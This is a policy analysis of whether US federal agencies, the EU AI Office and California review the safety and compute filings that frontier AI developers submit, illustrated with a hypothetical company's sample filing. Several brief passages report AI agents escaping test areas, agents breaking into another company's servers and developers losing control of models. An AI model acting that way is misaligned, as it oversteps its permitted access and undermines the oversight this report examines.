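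Whether part of a report should be made public depends on what it contains. A list of people who can copy the model's weights would help a thief and be of no use to outside researchers. A description of how a company tested for virology skills should mostly be public, because biologists outside government may see at once that the test was too easy. The company could remove the dangerous details and publish the method and the score.

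### A model filing

Larkmoor could have sent the following page on 2 March, a month before its run, instead of the short notice it sent. All the numbers are invented.

| Field | Larkmoor's entry | Can a reviewer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Training starts 1 April and ends 28 August | Yes, against the cloud provider's bookings |
| Equipment | 60,000 rented chips at one site, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Yes, the provider can confirm it |
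| Chip-hours | 216 million available: 72 million for this run, 144 million for other teams | Total: yes. Split: only with Larkmoor's logs |
| Compute, from hardware | 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation | Arithmetic: yes. Utilisation: only with logs, after the run |
| Compute, from model size | 500 billion parameters and 28 trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10²⁵; later training adds 1.9 × 10²⁵; total 1.03 × 10²⁶ | Arithmetic: yes. Inputs: only with logs |
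| Access to weights | 41 employees can copy them; outside testers last attempted a break-in on 12 January | Yes, with an inspection and the testers' report |
| Virology tests, previous model | Completed 38 of 60 tasks without safeguards, 4 of 60 with them; transcripts attached | Yes, if reviewers can run the model |
| Effort behind those tests | Two teams spent 300 hours trying to get the best results | Hours: yes. Whether they really tried: trust |
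| Expected new abilities | Better at planning laboratory work; no better at evading monitoring | Trust, until tests in September |
| Condition for pausing | 45 of 60 virology tasks without safeguards, in tests at the halfway point and the end | Trust now; test records later |
| Internal use | AI makes 40,000 code changes a week; staff examine 5 per cent | Numbers: with logs. Quality of the reading: mostly trust |
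| Near misses since last filing | One: on 9 February an agent reached a server outside its test area; staff cut it off after 50 minutes | This one: with logs. That there were no others: trust |
| Officer | The head of research, by name, certifies the figures above and will report within four business days if planned compute rises by a quarter | Identity: yes. Care taken before signing: trust |

The two compute estimates differ by 1 per cent, but this offers only limited reassurance because Larkmoor supplied both, and a company that wanted to hide something could choose a parameter count to match. Larkmoor can't easily invent the provider's figure of 216 million chip-hours. If all of those hours went into this run, the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a reviewer with time to audit only one line should probably pick the split of hours between teams.

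The safety entries are harder to check than the equipment entries. A reviewer with access to the model could repeat the virology tests, but a low score might still mean that the testers gave up early. Some entries that a reviewer must at first take on trust can be checked later. Larkmoor has predicted in writing that the new model will be no better at evading monitoring, and has named the score at which it will pause. If the halfway test in June gives 47 out of 60 and the chips keep running, a reviewer will be able to see that in the provider's usage records.

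## What has the US federal government collected, and was it reviewed?

Section 702.7 never took effect, but BIS had already issued one compulsory survey, on 26 January 2024, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, very large models. In its Federal Register notice that September, BIS confirmed that it had collected answers but did not say what anyone had done with them.

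### The 2023 order and the survey

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from two groups. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to, had to report on the four subjects that BIS later copied into section 702.7. Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

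The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by size (at least tens of billions of parameters) and partly by how well it could perform tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. It also set compute thresholds, which BIS could update. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one. BIS planned a separate survey for these models.

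BIS regularly runs compulsory surveys of US industries, usually at the request of the armed forces, NASA or another agency. Most include questions about employment, supply chains, finances and production. BIS analysts use the answers to compare companies' performance and to warn of shrinking manufacturing capacity. They do review the answers, but their purpose is to describe an industry, so they could read an AI company's answers in full without assessing whether its safeguards work.

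The September 2024 proposal would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reporting. Companies that had answered the survey in full would have had to report only changes. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had issued a final rule.

### Can a law on industrial supply require standing reports?

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI companies to report, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president act to ensure that US industry can supply what national defence needs. To carry out the Act, the president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. A 2012 order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS.

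BIS therefore had to explain why questions about AI safety counted as questions about supply. In its notice, BIS first states that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models to make their equipment more accurate and manoeuvrable, and that larger models could improve it further. It argues that American manufacturers will need these larger models because other countries are building them into their own defences, so the government has to know how many US companies can build them and whether it should encourage more to do so.

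BIS said it needed companies' test results and cybersecurity details to judge which models were fit for defence work. A model that behaves unpredictably is of little use in a weapon, where a mistake could kill someone, and an army can't depend on a model that an enemy can disable.

The argument is weaker for misuse. BIS also wanted to know whether a model made it easier for terrorists or other non-state actors to get biological weapons. It said the answers would help the government decide whether to invest in the defence industry to counteract such dangers, or to ensure there were safeguards against theft and misuse. But an official who learns that a chatbot can help someone grow a virus mainly wants the developer to fix the chatbot, which seems only distantly related to the supply of military equipment.

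Whether the reports could continue indefinitely is also disputed. The Act expressly permits "industry studies", and a study normally ends. Section 702.7 had no end date, and a company would have had to report every quarter for as long as it stayed above the threshold. BIS could reply that the Act also mentions regulations, reports and record-keeping, none of which suggests a single questionnaire, and that the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. It could add that AI changes too quickly for one survey to stay accurate, which is roughly what it meant by the need for an "ongoing assessment".

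BIS could not have counted on the courts to accept its interpretation. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. The questions about who was building large models, and how securely, would probably have been the easiest to defend, and those about biological weapons the hardest. BIS never issued a final rule, so the argument could not be tested against one.

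The choice of statute also limited how BIS could respond to a troubling report. Suppose Larkmoor had reported its virology results and a biologist at BIS had found its safeguards inadequate. BIS could have used its information power to demand more records, visit Larkmoor's offices or question its staff under oath, but not to order Larkmoor to pause the run. For that, BIS would have had to pass the finding on to another authority.

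### What is known about review

BIS doesn't say in its notice how many companies received the survey, how many answered, who read the answers or what anyone decided based on them. Under the parts of section 4.2 that the notice reproduces, the Secretary must require information from companies, but no official has to review it.

This silence is only weak evidence that nobody read the answers, because the Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule covers survey answers too. Even if engineers had studied every answer and found serious problems, the public would not have heard about them.

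Confidentiality only partly explains what BIS left out. BIS could have said how many officials read the answers, how many follow-up questions they sent and whether they had finished, without revealing anything about a particular company. An outsider can't tell whether BIS omitted these details because it had little to report or because the notice was about a proposed rule, not the survey.

In the notice, BIS refers to companies that had submitted "complete information", which suggests it expected someone to check at least whether answers were complete. It would also have needed to keep the survey answers in usable form, because later filings would have reported only changes to them.

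BIS's estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds is harder to interpret, because it came more than seven months after the survey. BIS also stated that the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a public analysis by Epoch AI. An agency that had compiled its survey answers should have been able to give a narrower range. BIS may have chosen not to, since with so few companies, competitors might have learned something from an exact count. The range therefore doesn't show that nobody read the answers, but it gives no sign that BIS learned anything from them that it couldn't have learned from Epoch AI.

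BIS asked the public for particular help on how often companies should report, how to collect and store their "extremely sensitive" information, and where to set the thresholds. It welcomed comments on everything else too, but did not single out review of the filings.

The notice's estimate of 5,000 hours a year covers only the companies' time. BIS gives no estimate of officials' time or of the cost to the government. It planned to collect the AI reports under an existing approval for all its industry surveys, and said the extra work for companies was too small to require a change in that approval's estimates. If officials spent one hour reading for every ten hours companies spent preparing the reports, reading them would have taken 500 hours a year, or about a quarter of one person's job, though checking whether the contents were true would have taken much longer.

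The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI, but not the underlying power, which comes from the Act and the 2012 delegation. As long as Congress keeps the Act in force, a president could order another survey without a new law. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, the consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) still treats the Act as the exception to the general rule that an executive order can't force companies to hand over their models.

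### Testing without filings

Trump issued his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks companies for access to models rather than documents. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things with other departments.

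The order provides for a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA uses the classified process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in its section on these measures authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

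If a company takes part, someone in government has to examine its model, which the Biden scheme did not ensure. But the examination is narrow. If Larkmoor's model were alarmingly good at virology but poor at hacking, the order would give the NSA no reason to designate it. Larkmoor could also decline to take part, and the order would not require it to report the virology results to anyone.

The order is more specific about software flaws. It sets up a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily work with the government to find vulnerabilities. Officials must confirm that the flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the distribution of fixes. Biden's section 4.2 listed no comparable steps for handling companies' reports.

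Outsiders can't tell whether the testing works. De Mooy wrote on 5 August that the White House intended to keep the framework secret, and that for the previous eight weeks the process had operated informally, without published criteria or timelines. During that time OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. Roughly 100 organisations had early access to models, but the government had not published how it chose them. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

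De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable and that some of the methods should stay secret. She points out that export-control rules have long combined secret assessments with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies can tell whether the rules apply to them. She wants the government to publish the categories of ability that lead to a review, give companies written reasons and a right of appeal, and allow a model's release if the time runs out. The order doesn't specify when the 30 days begin or what happens when they end.

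She would also require annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Those figures would reveal very little about any model, and the public account of the 2024 survey lacks similar information.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The government also showed in the summer of 2026 that it did not need a reporting law to stop a company from offering its models. According to De Mooy, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Customers lost a supplier without warning, and the government had published no criteria for issuing or reversing the order.

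Export controls normally govern what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners, but De Mooy describes a shutdown that affected every downstream customer. The shutdown went much further than anything BIS could have ordered under its survey power. Its severity doesn't show that the evidence behind it was good, and without a published finding, outsiders can't judge whether officials had examined the models carefully, reacted to a single report or had some other reason.

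De Mooy doubts that participation in the testing framework is voluntary in practice. She thinks companies probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them, and the shutdown gives them an obvious reason to think so. This pressure may get officials access to more models. It could also make a company reluctant to volunteer bad news, because no published standard sets out what the consequences might be.

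The September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies is also voluntary, so it does not legally require companies to send the government anything.

### The bills before Congress

Several bills would make reporting compulsory again. They differ a good deal in what they require officials to do with the reports.

| Proposal | What companies would provide | Who would receive it | Who would have to examine it |
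|---|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (discussion draft) | Frameworks and reports on their models' risks | The public | Outside auditors certified by CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports and three-monthly risk summaries | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Under Secretary |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports of incidents and dangerous abilities within 7 days | The Secretary of Commerce | Nobody by name; the Secretary may work with other agencies to analyse them |
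| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports within 15 days | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary must audit the company after determining that a covered incident occurred |

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The copy on Trahan's website (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026) has no bill number. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 269-page draft applies its transparency duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft relies on private auditors to check compliance. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

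Unlike the 2023 order, the FRONTIER Act would legally require the government to review developers' reports. Under the House text, the Under Secretary "shall review" each report that a developer submits through the bill's confidential channels, and "may review" reports from members of the public.

The bill would also help officials notice missing reports. A large developer would need a current registration, renewed every year, to develop or operate a frontier model, and the Under Secretary would publish the list of registered companies. If Larkmoor were on the list but its summary did not arrive, a clerk could notice and call. However, the registration would cover owners, offices and contacts but not planned training runs, so in this respect the bill would require less than BIS asked for in 2024.

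The duty to review has no deadline, and the Under Secretary doesn't have to record a conclusion on each report or reply to the company. An official could comply by reading a summary a year after it arrived and doing nothing more. From January 2028 the Under Secretary would send Congress an annual report on the incidents reviewed, which would show that some review had taken place. That report need not cover the quarterly risk summaries, so Congress might not learn whether anyone had read them.

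Funding the review would also be difficult, because the fees large developers would pay under the bill are set to cover only the cost of registration. Only staff with a specific need to know could see the reports. This reduces the risk of a leak, but it might make an official hesitate to show a difficult passage to an expert in another office.

State attorneys general could be a second set of readers, since they could choose to receive the same reports. They could also sue a developer that broke the reporting rules. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation, and each further day of a violation would count as another. The bill forbids knowingly false statements only in the public report a company issues with a new model. For false statements in the confidential filings, officials would have to rely on the general federal law that makes it a crime to lie to the government.

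The FRONTIER Act would also let the government act on bad findings. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would report at least every six months and refer any model posing an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, including its use inside the company, for 45 days on a preliminary determination and for 90 days on a written finding. If Anthropic's models had gone offline under such a law, the government would have had to give written reasons to keep them suspended past the preliminary stage.

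Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give the Secretary of Commerce 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about any report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to review reports, but that deadline would be hard to meet unless someone read each one quickly. Less urgent reports could wait much longer. The bill has a separate 30-day deadline for telling Congress about reports, but as worded it seems to apply only to supplementary ones.

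Besides accidents, the bill would require a company to report a model's ability to give serious help with biological weapons, so Larkmoor's virology results might well qualify. The company would also have to report near misses in which only luck, or somebody outside the company, prevented serious harm. It would not have to report anything if nothing on the list had happened. The Secretary would first have to write rules saying which models and developers the law covers.

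The hardest trade-off in the bill is over what officials may do with a report. They could not use it to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it, and nobody could use it as evidence against the company in court. These limits should make companies more candid. But the bill still lets agencies use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. If the Secretary read Larkmoor's virology results and ordered better safeguards, Larkmoor could argue that the order was regulation rather than mitigation. The bill leaves that dispute to a court, and Larkmoor might train another model before the court ruled.

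The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security further duties after the Secretary determines that a covered incident took place. Someone must read the company's report before the Secretary can make that determination. According to Steptoe, the duties include a compliance audit and a report to Congress, and the Secretary could also order action in proportion to the danger. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

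Under another bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, the Federal Trade Commission would set rules for what developers of the largest models must tell the public about training and testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

All of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's oversight agenda includes AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.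 Trahan released a section-by-section outline on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The wording of the duty to review could still change.

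## Does the EU AI Office review what developers send it?

The US bills are still waiting for a vote, but the EU already requires reporting. The EU AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. A year later the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, gained the power to enforce them. The AI Office almost certainly reads a good part of what developers send it, but the Act seldom requires it to, and the Office has published very little about what it found.

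### What a company has to send

Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for "systemic risk" or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Larkmoor's run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at a steady pace from 1 April, would cross the EU threshold around 16 April. If only the crossing counted, the notice could wait until the end of the month. But Larkmoor knows when it commits to the run that it will cross the threshold. If it commits on 10 February, the notice is due by 24 February, five weeks before training starts. Under the quarterly US proposal, Larkmoor would have reported the same decision on 15 April.

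The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For Larkmoor, that is little more than its compute estimate, so the notice could be brief and omit the virology results.

The AI Office receives safety information in other documents. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, but the authorities receive it on request, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), an article by the compliance consultancy Nemko Digital. A provider of a systemic-risk model must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

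The most informative filings probably come from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise a framework for assessing and limiting severe risks, and a report on each model the chapter covers. Larkmoor's virology tests would belong in a model report.

It is less clear how far these duties apply to a model that a company keeps in-house. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*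 (2026). Article 52 supports her view, at least for models intended for release, since it requires notice before the model exists. A company that never intends to sell its model could still dispute the duty. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model.

### Companies that did not sign the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

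A company that, like Meta, has not signed the Code must still notify the Commission, keep documentation, manage systemic risks and report serious incidents, because the Act requires it. But it has not promised to send a framework or model reports in the form the Code sets out. It must show in some other way that it complies, and the AI Office may need to ask for evidence that a signatory would have sent unprompted.

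Signing the Code can also affect a fine, presumably in the company's favour. Under *Article 101* in the European Commission's online text, the Commission must take account of commitments made under the Code when it sets the amount. It may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model.

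### What the Commission must do with a filing

Suppose Larkmoor's notice arrives on 24 February and accepts that the planned model poses systemic risk. Article 52 then requires the Commission only to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date. The Commission doesn't have to check the compute estimate, reply to Larkmoor or record a conclusion. Article 52 also doesn't require Larkmoor to wait for an answer.

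If Larkmoor argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, the Commission must reject the argument if it is not well enough substantiated, so an official has to read it. The Act does not guarantee that anyone will read the filing of a company that accepts that its model poses systemic risk.

Most of the remaining provisions are optional for the Commission. The table draws on the European Commission's texts of Articles 52 and 101, on *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, and on two sets of implementing rules discussed below.

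| Event | What the Commission must do | What it may do | Deadline for the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company notifies it of a model | Ensure publication of an up-to-date list | Ask for documents | None |
| The company disputes the classification | Reject weak arguments | Ask for documents | None |
| Nobody notifies it of a systemic-risk model | Nothing | Designate the model itself | None |
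| The scientific panel sends an alert | Evaluate the alert and decide whether to act | Use any of its powers | Two weeks |
| The panel asks for a company's documents | Assess the request and give reasons for a refusal | Obtain the documents and share them | Two weeks |
| A company's answers are insufficient | Nothing | Evaluate the model | None |
| An evaluation raises serious concern | Nothing | Ask for safeguards, restriction or withdrawal | None |
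| A company breaks the rules | Hear the company before fining it | Impose a fine | Must allow at least 21 days for a reply |

None of these articles requires anyone to read a model report, an incident report or technical documentation. Article 92 implies some reading, since someone has to judge that the information the AI Office already has is "insufficient" before the office can evaluate a model to check compliance.

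Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a worrying passage in a filing isn't enough by itself. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't mention an evaluation and requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". As worded, the Commission seems to need more evidence to ask a company for better safeguards than to ask it to take the model off the market, though a court might well expect an evaluation in both cases.

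It is unclear whether the list of systemic-risk models has been published. The duty to publish it has no start date and is limited by trade-secret protection. In a press release at the end of July 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission announced a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, but did not mention a list of models. In September, the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

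A published list would be useful even without details of the filings. If a company had announced a very large model that wasn't on the list, journalists could ask whether the company had failed to notify the Commission or had persuaded it to make an exception.

### The two-week deadlines

The scientific panel is a group of 60 outside experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Within two weeks, the AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rules.

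But the duty applies to the panel's alert, not to the company's filing. A majority of the panel must support an alert, which means 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete. The AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert is then incomplete until the answer arrives.

The panel may also lack the documents it would need to notice a problem. To see a company's documents, panel members have to ask the AI Office, which has two weeks to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If Larkmoor's model report contained a weak virology test, a biologist on the panel could spot it only if the AI Office shared the report or the panel already had a reason to ask for it.

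*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the European Commission will run evaluations and impose fines, also requires the Commission to acknowledge receipt "without delay" when a company replies to preliminary findings against it. The regulation limits how long the Commission can wait before imposing a fine, but neither deadline requires anyone to read a filing when it arrives.

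The same regulation gives reviewers unusually strong powers. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including its weights and source code. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't see what the evaluators try. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding of infringement, before opening formal proceedings.

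### A year of dialogues

For the first year, the AI Office received filings but could not enforce the rules. The European Commission says on a help page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, that the AI Office has received information from companies since 2025 and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

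This is better evidence of review than anything BIS published about its 2024 survey, because officials who spend months discussing a company's risk assessment with its engineers have almost certainly read some of it. But the page doesn't give the number of companies or meetings, identify the documents officials examined, or describe any practice that a company changed as a result.

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, took part in the supervision on the companies' side. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he describes the supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". He was well placed to know, but a lawyer for the companies might say this whether the reviewer was helpful or lenient.

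### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's summary, gives 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

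Mätzler says that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a company. According to Mondaq, a company can legally ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model. But when the request is about the model itself, Article 91 requires the provider to answer, and a provider that doesn't can be fined.

Accounts also differ on who received which questions. Borak reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and training. According to Mondaq, the questions sent to more than 30 companies were about copyright and training data, and the recipients had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. A separate set of questions about safety went to an unknown number of advanced developers. Nemko Digital, relying on a Euractiv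 interview with Virkkunen, draws the same distinction. If Mondaq and Nemko Digital are right, readers can infer little from the figure of 30 about how many companies had to answer questions about dangerous models.

The safety questions seem well chosen. Nemko Digital reports that they covered digital and physical security, including protection against theft of a model by people or other AI systems. They also covered what access companies gave outside evaluators, what the companies did about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. To answer the question about recommendations, a company has to describe something it did, and an official can check that with the evaluator.

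Some developers received no request. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48. This is the clearest public sign that officials are reading what developers send under the Act, although the companies were answering questions rather than filing the notifications or model reports they must send without being asked. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

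Officials have said much less about what they learned. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about the summer's breaches, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was in close contact with the companies but gave no details. His answer doesn't make clear whether the Commission first learned of the breaches from incident reports or from the news.

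### Who does the reading

The AI Office is larger than the group that reviews filings. The European Commission's page *European AI Office* lists six units. Several promote AI instead of supervising it, including one that works on AI in health and another on robotics. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety unit and 34 in regulation and compliance.

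Virkkunen gave the European Parliament slightly different figures before the enforcement powers began. She counted more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Both counts put the safety staff at about 40. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaigning organisation, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. She wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

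The AI Office has 72 people in the two units and a little over 30 replies to read, or about two officials for each company. That is enough to read the replies carefully, but they also write guidance, hold the dialogues and prepare evaluations. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

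The AI Office was less well staffed when the filings started. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in autumn 2025 the office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, far below what AI companies pay, and staff had to be EU citizens. Hiring took months, and some candidates took other jobs in the meantime. By July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to support the testing and evaluation of models.

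Outside help is harder to measure. In its FAQ, the European Commission mentions a call for tenders for technical assistance on AI safety, one part of which covers the evaluation of AI agents. The call does not show how many contractors the Commission hired or whether they see companies' filings. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models so that it does not have to rely only on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

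The scientific panel has the widest expertise. The European Commission's list of members includes specialists in cyberattacks, model testing and compute measurement. Most are academics, and they serve renewable two-year terms. But the panel first met only shortly before the enforcement powers began, so it could have done little with the first year's filings. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents where developers had lost control of models. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

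The AI Office can also compare filings with what others tell it. It has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers at AI companies and for businesses that build products on their models. If Larkmoor reported one training run and an employee described two, the AI Office would have good reason to ask for the logs.

### Can an informal review be trusted?

The review may well be better for being informal. If an engineer at the AI Office notices that Larkmoor's chips could perform three times the computation it declared, she can ask why in a call and might have the logs within a week. A formal request under Article 91 has to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. Larkmoor's lawyers would draft the answer and have every reason to include as little as possible. The company's engineers are more likely to mention in an ordinary meeting that a safeguard only partly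 works.

Some evidence suggests that officials learned useful things from the dialogues. Virkkunen was content to leave some developers out of the formal requests because of what the Commission had already discussed with them, which would make little sense if officials had learned nothing from those discussions. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had stayed away from the dialogues.

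The same facts are also consistent with a much weaker review. A company that talks often with the AI Office may avoid written questions, which it would have to answer completely or risk a fine. If the largest developers have the closest contact, the AI Office may have the fewest formal records on them. The Act requires the AI Office to tell the AI Board, which represents the member states, about formal measures that follow an alert from the panel, but this requirement doesn't cover informal dialogue. A company could therefore satisfy the AI Office without any other authority knowing why.

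The breaches in the summer of 2026 don't show whether the AI Office reviews what developers send it. They came to light after almost a year of dialogues, and Regnier said in September that it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, according to Cornelißen, which suggests that the Commission was not satisfied with their precautions. But the breaches could have happened even with careful review, because a reviewer can miss a flaw in a company's test environment or the company can ignore good advice. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know whether the AI Office had asked how the companies isolated their tests, and what they answered.

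Critics have concentrated on enforcement, which is more visible than the review of filings. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, records complaints in October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In a July letter to the Commission, SaferAI and other organisations argued that the regime's credibility depends on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". Fines would show that the Commission was willing to act, but would provide little evidence of how it reviewed the filings in which it found nothing wrong.

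Under Article 93, the Commission can put some of the informal work on record. If a company offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding by a formal decision and close the matter. For example, Larkmoor might agree to have outside biologists repeat its virology tests before release. The decision would identify the risk and Larkmoor's promise to address it. The Commission could fine Larkmoor for breaking the promise only if it also established an infringement under Article 101.

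## Must California, New York and Illinois read the reports they receive?

California must review incident reports from developers, but its law doesn't mention reviewing the quarterly risk summaries. That law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, before New York's or Illinois's. During its first year, AI agents at a San Francisco company broke into another company's servers, and state officials concluded that nobody had to report the break-in.

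### What Cal OES has to do with each filing

Under SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, "shall review" critical safety incident reports from frontier developers and "may review" those from members of the public. The office therefore has to read a developer's report of an incident but could ignore a customer's report of the same incident.

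Cal OES must set up a confidential way to submit the risk summaries, limit access to staff with a "specific need to know" and guard against unauthorised access. It could apparently meet all three requirements without reading any of the summaries.

| Filing | Who must send it | Must Cal OES review it? | May Cal OES pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report from a developer | Any developer above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, with no deadline | Yes, to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies |
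| Incident report from the public | Nobody | No | Yes, to the same bodies |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Notice of a training run | Nobody | No such filing | No such filing |

The FRONTIER Act in Congress uses the same pair of verbs, and California's version shares some of its weaknesses. Cal OES doesn't have to record a conclusion or reply to the company, and the section gives it no power to ask the company questions.

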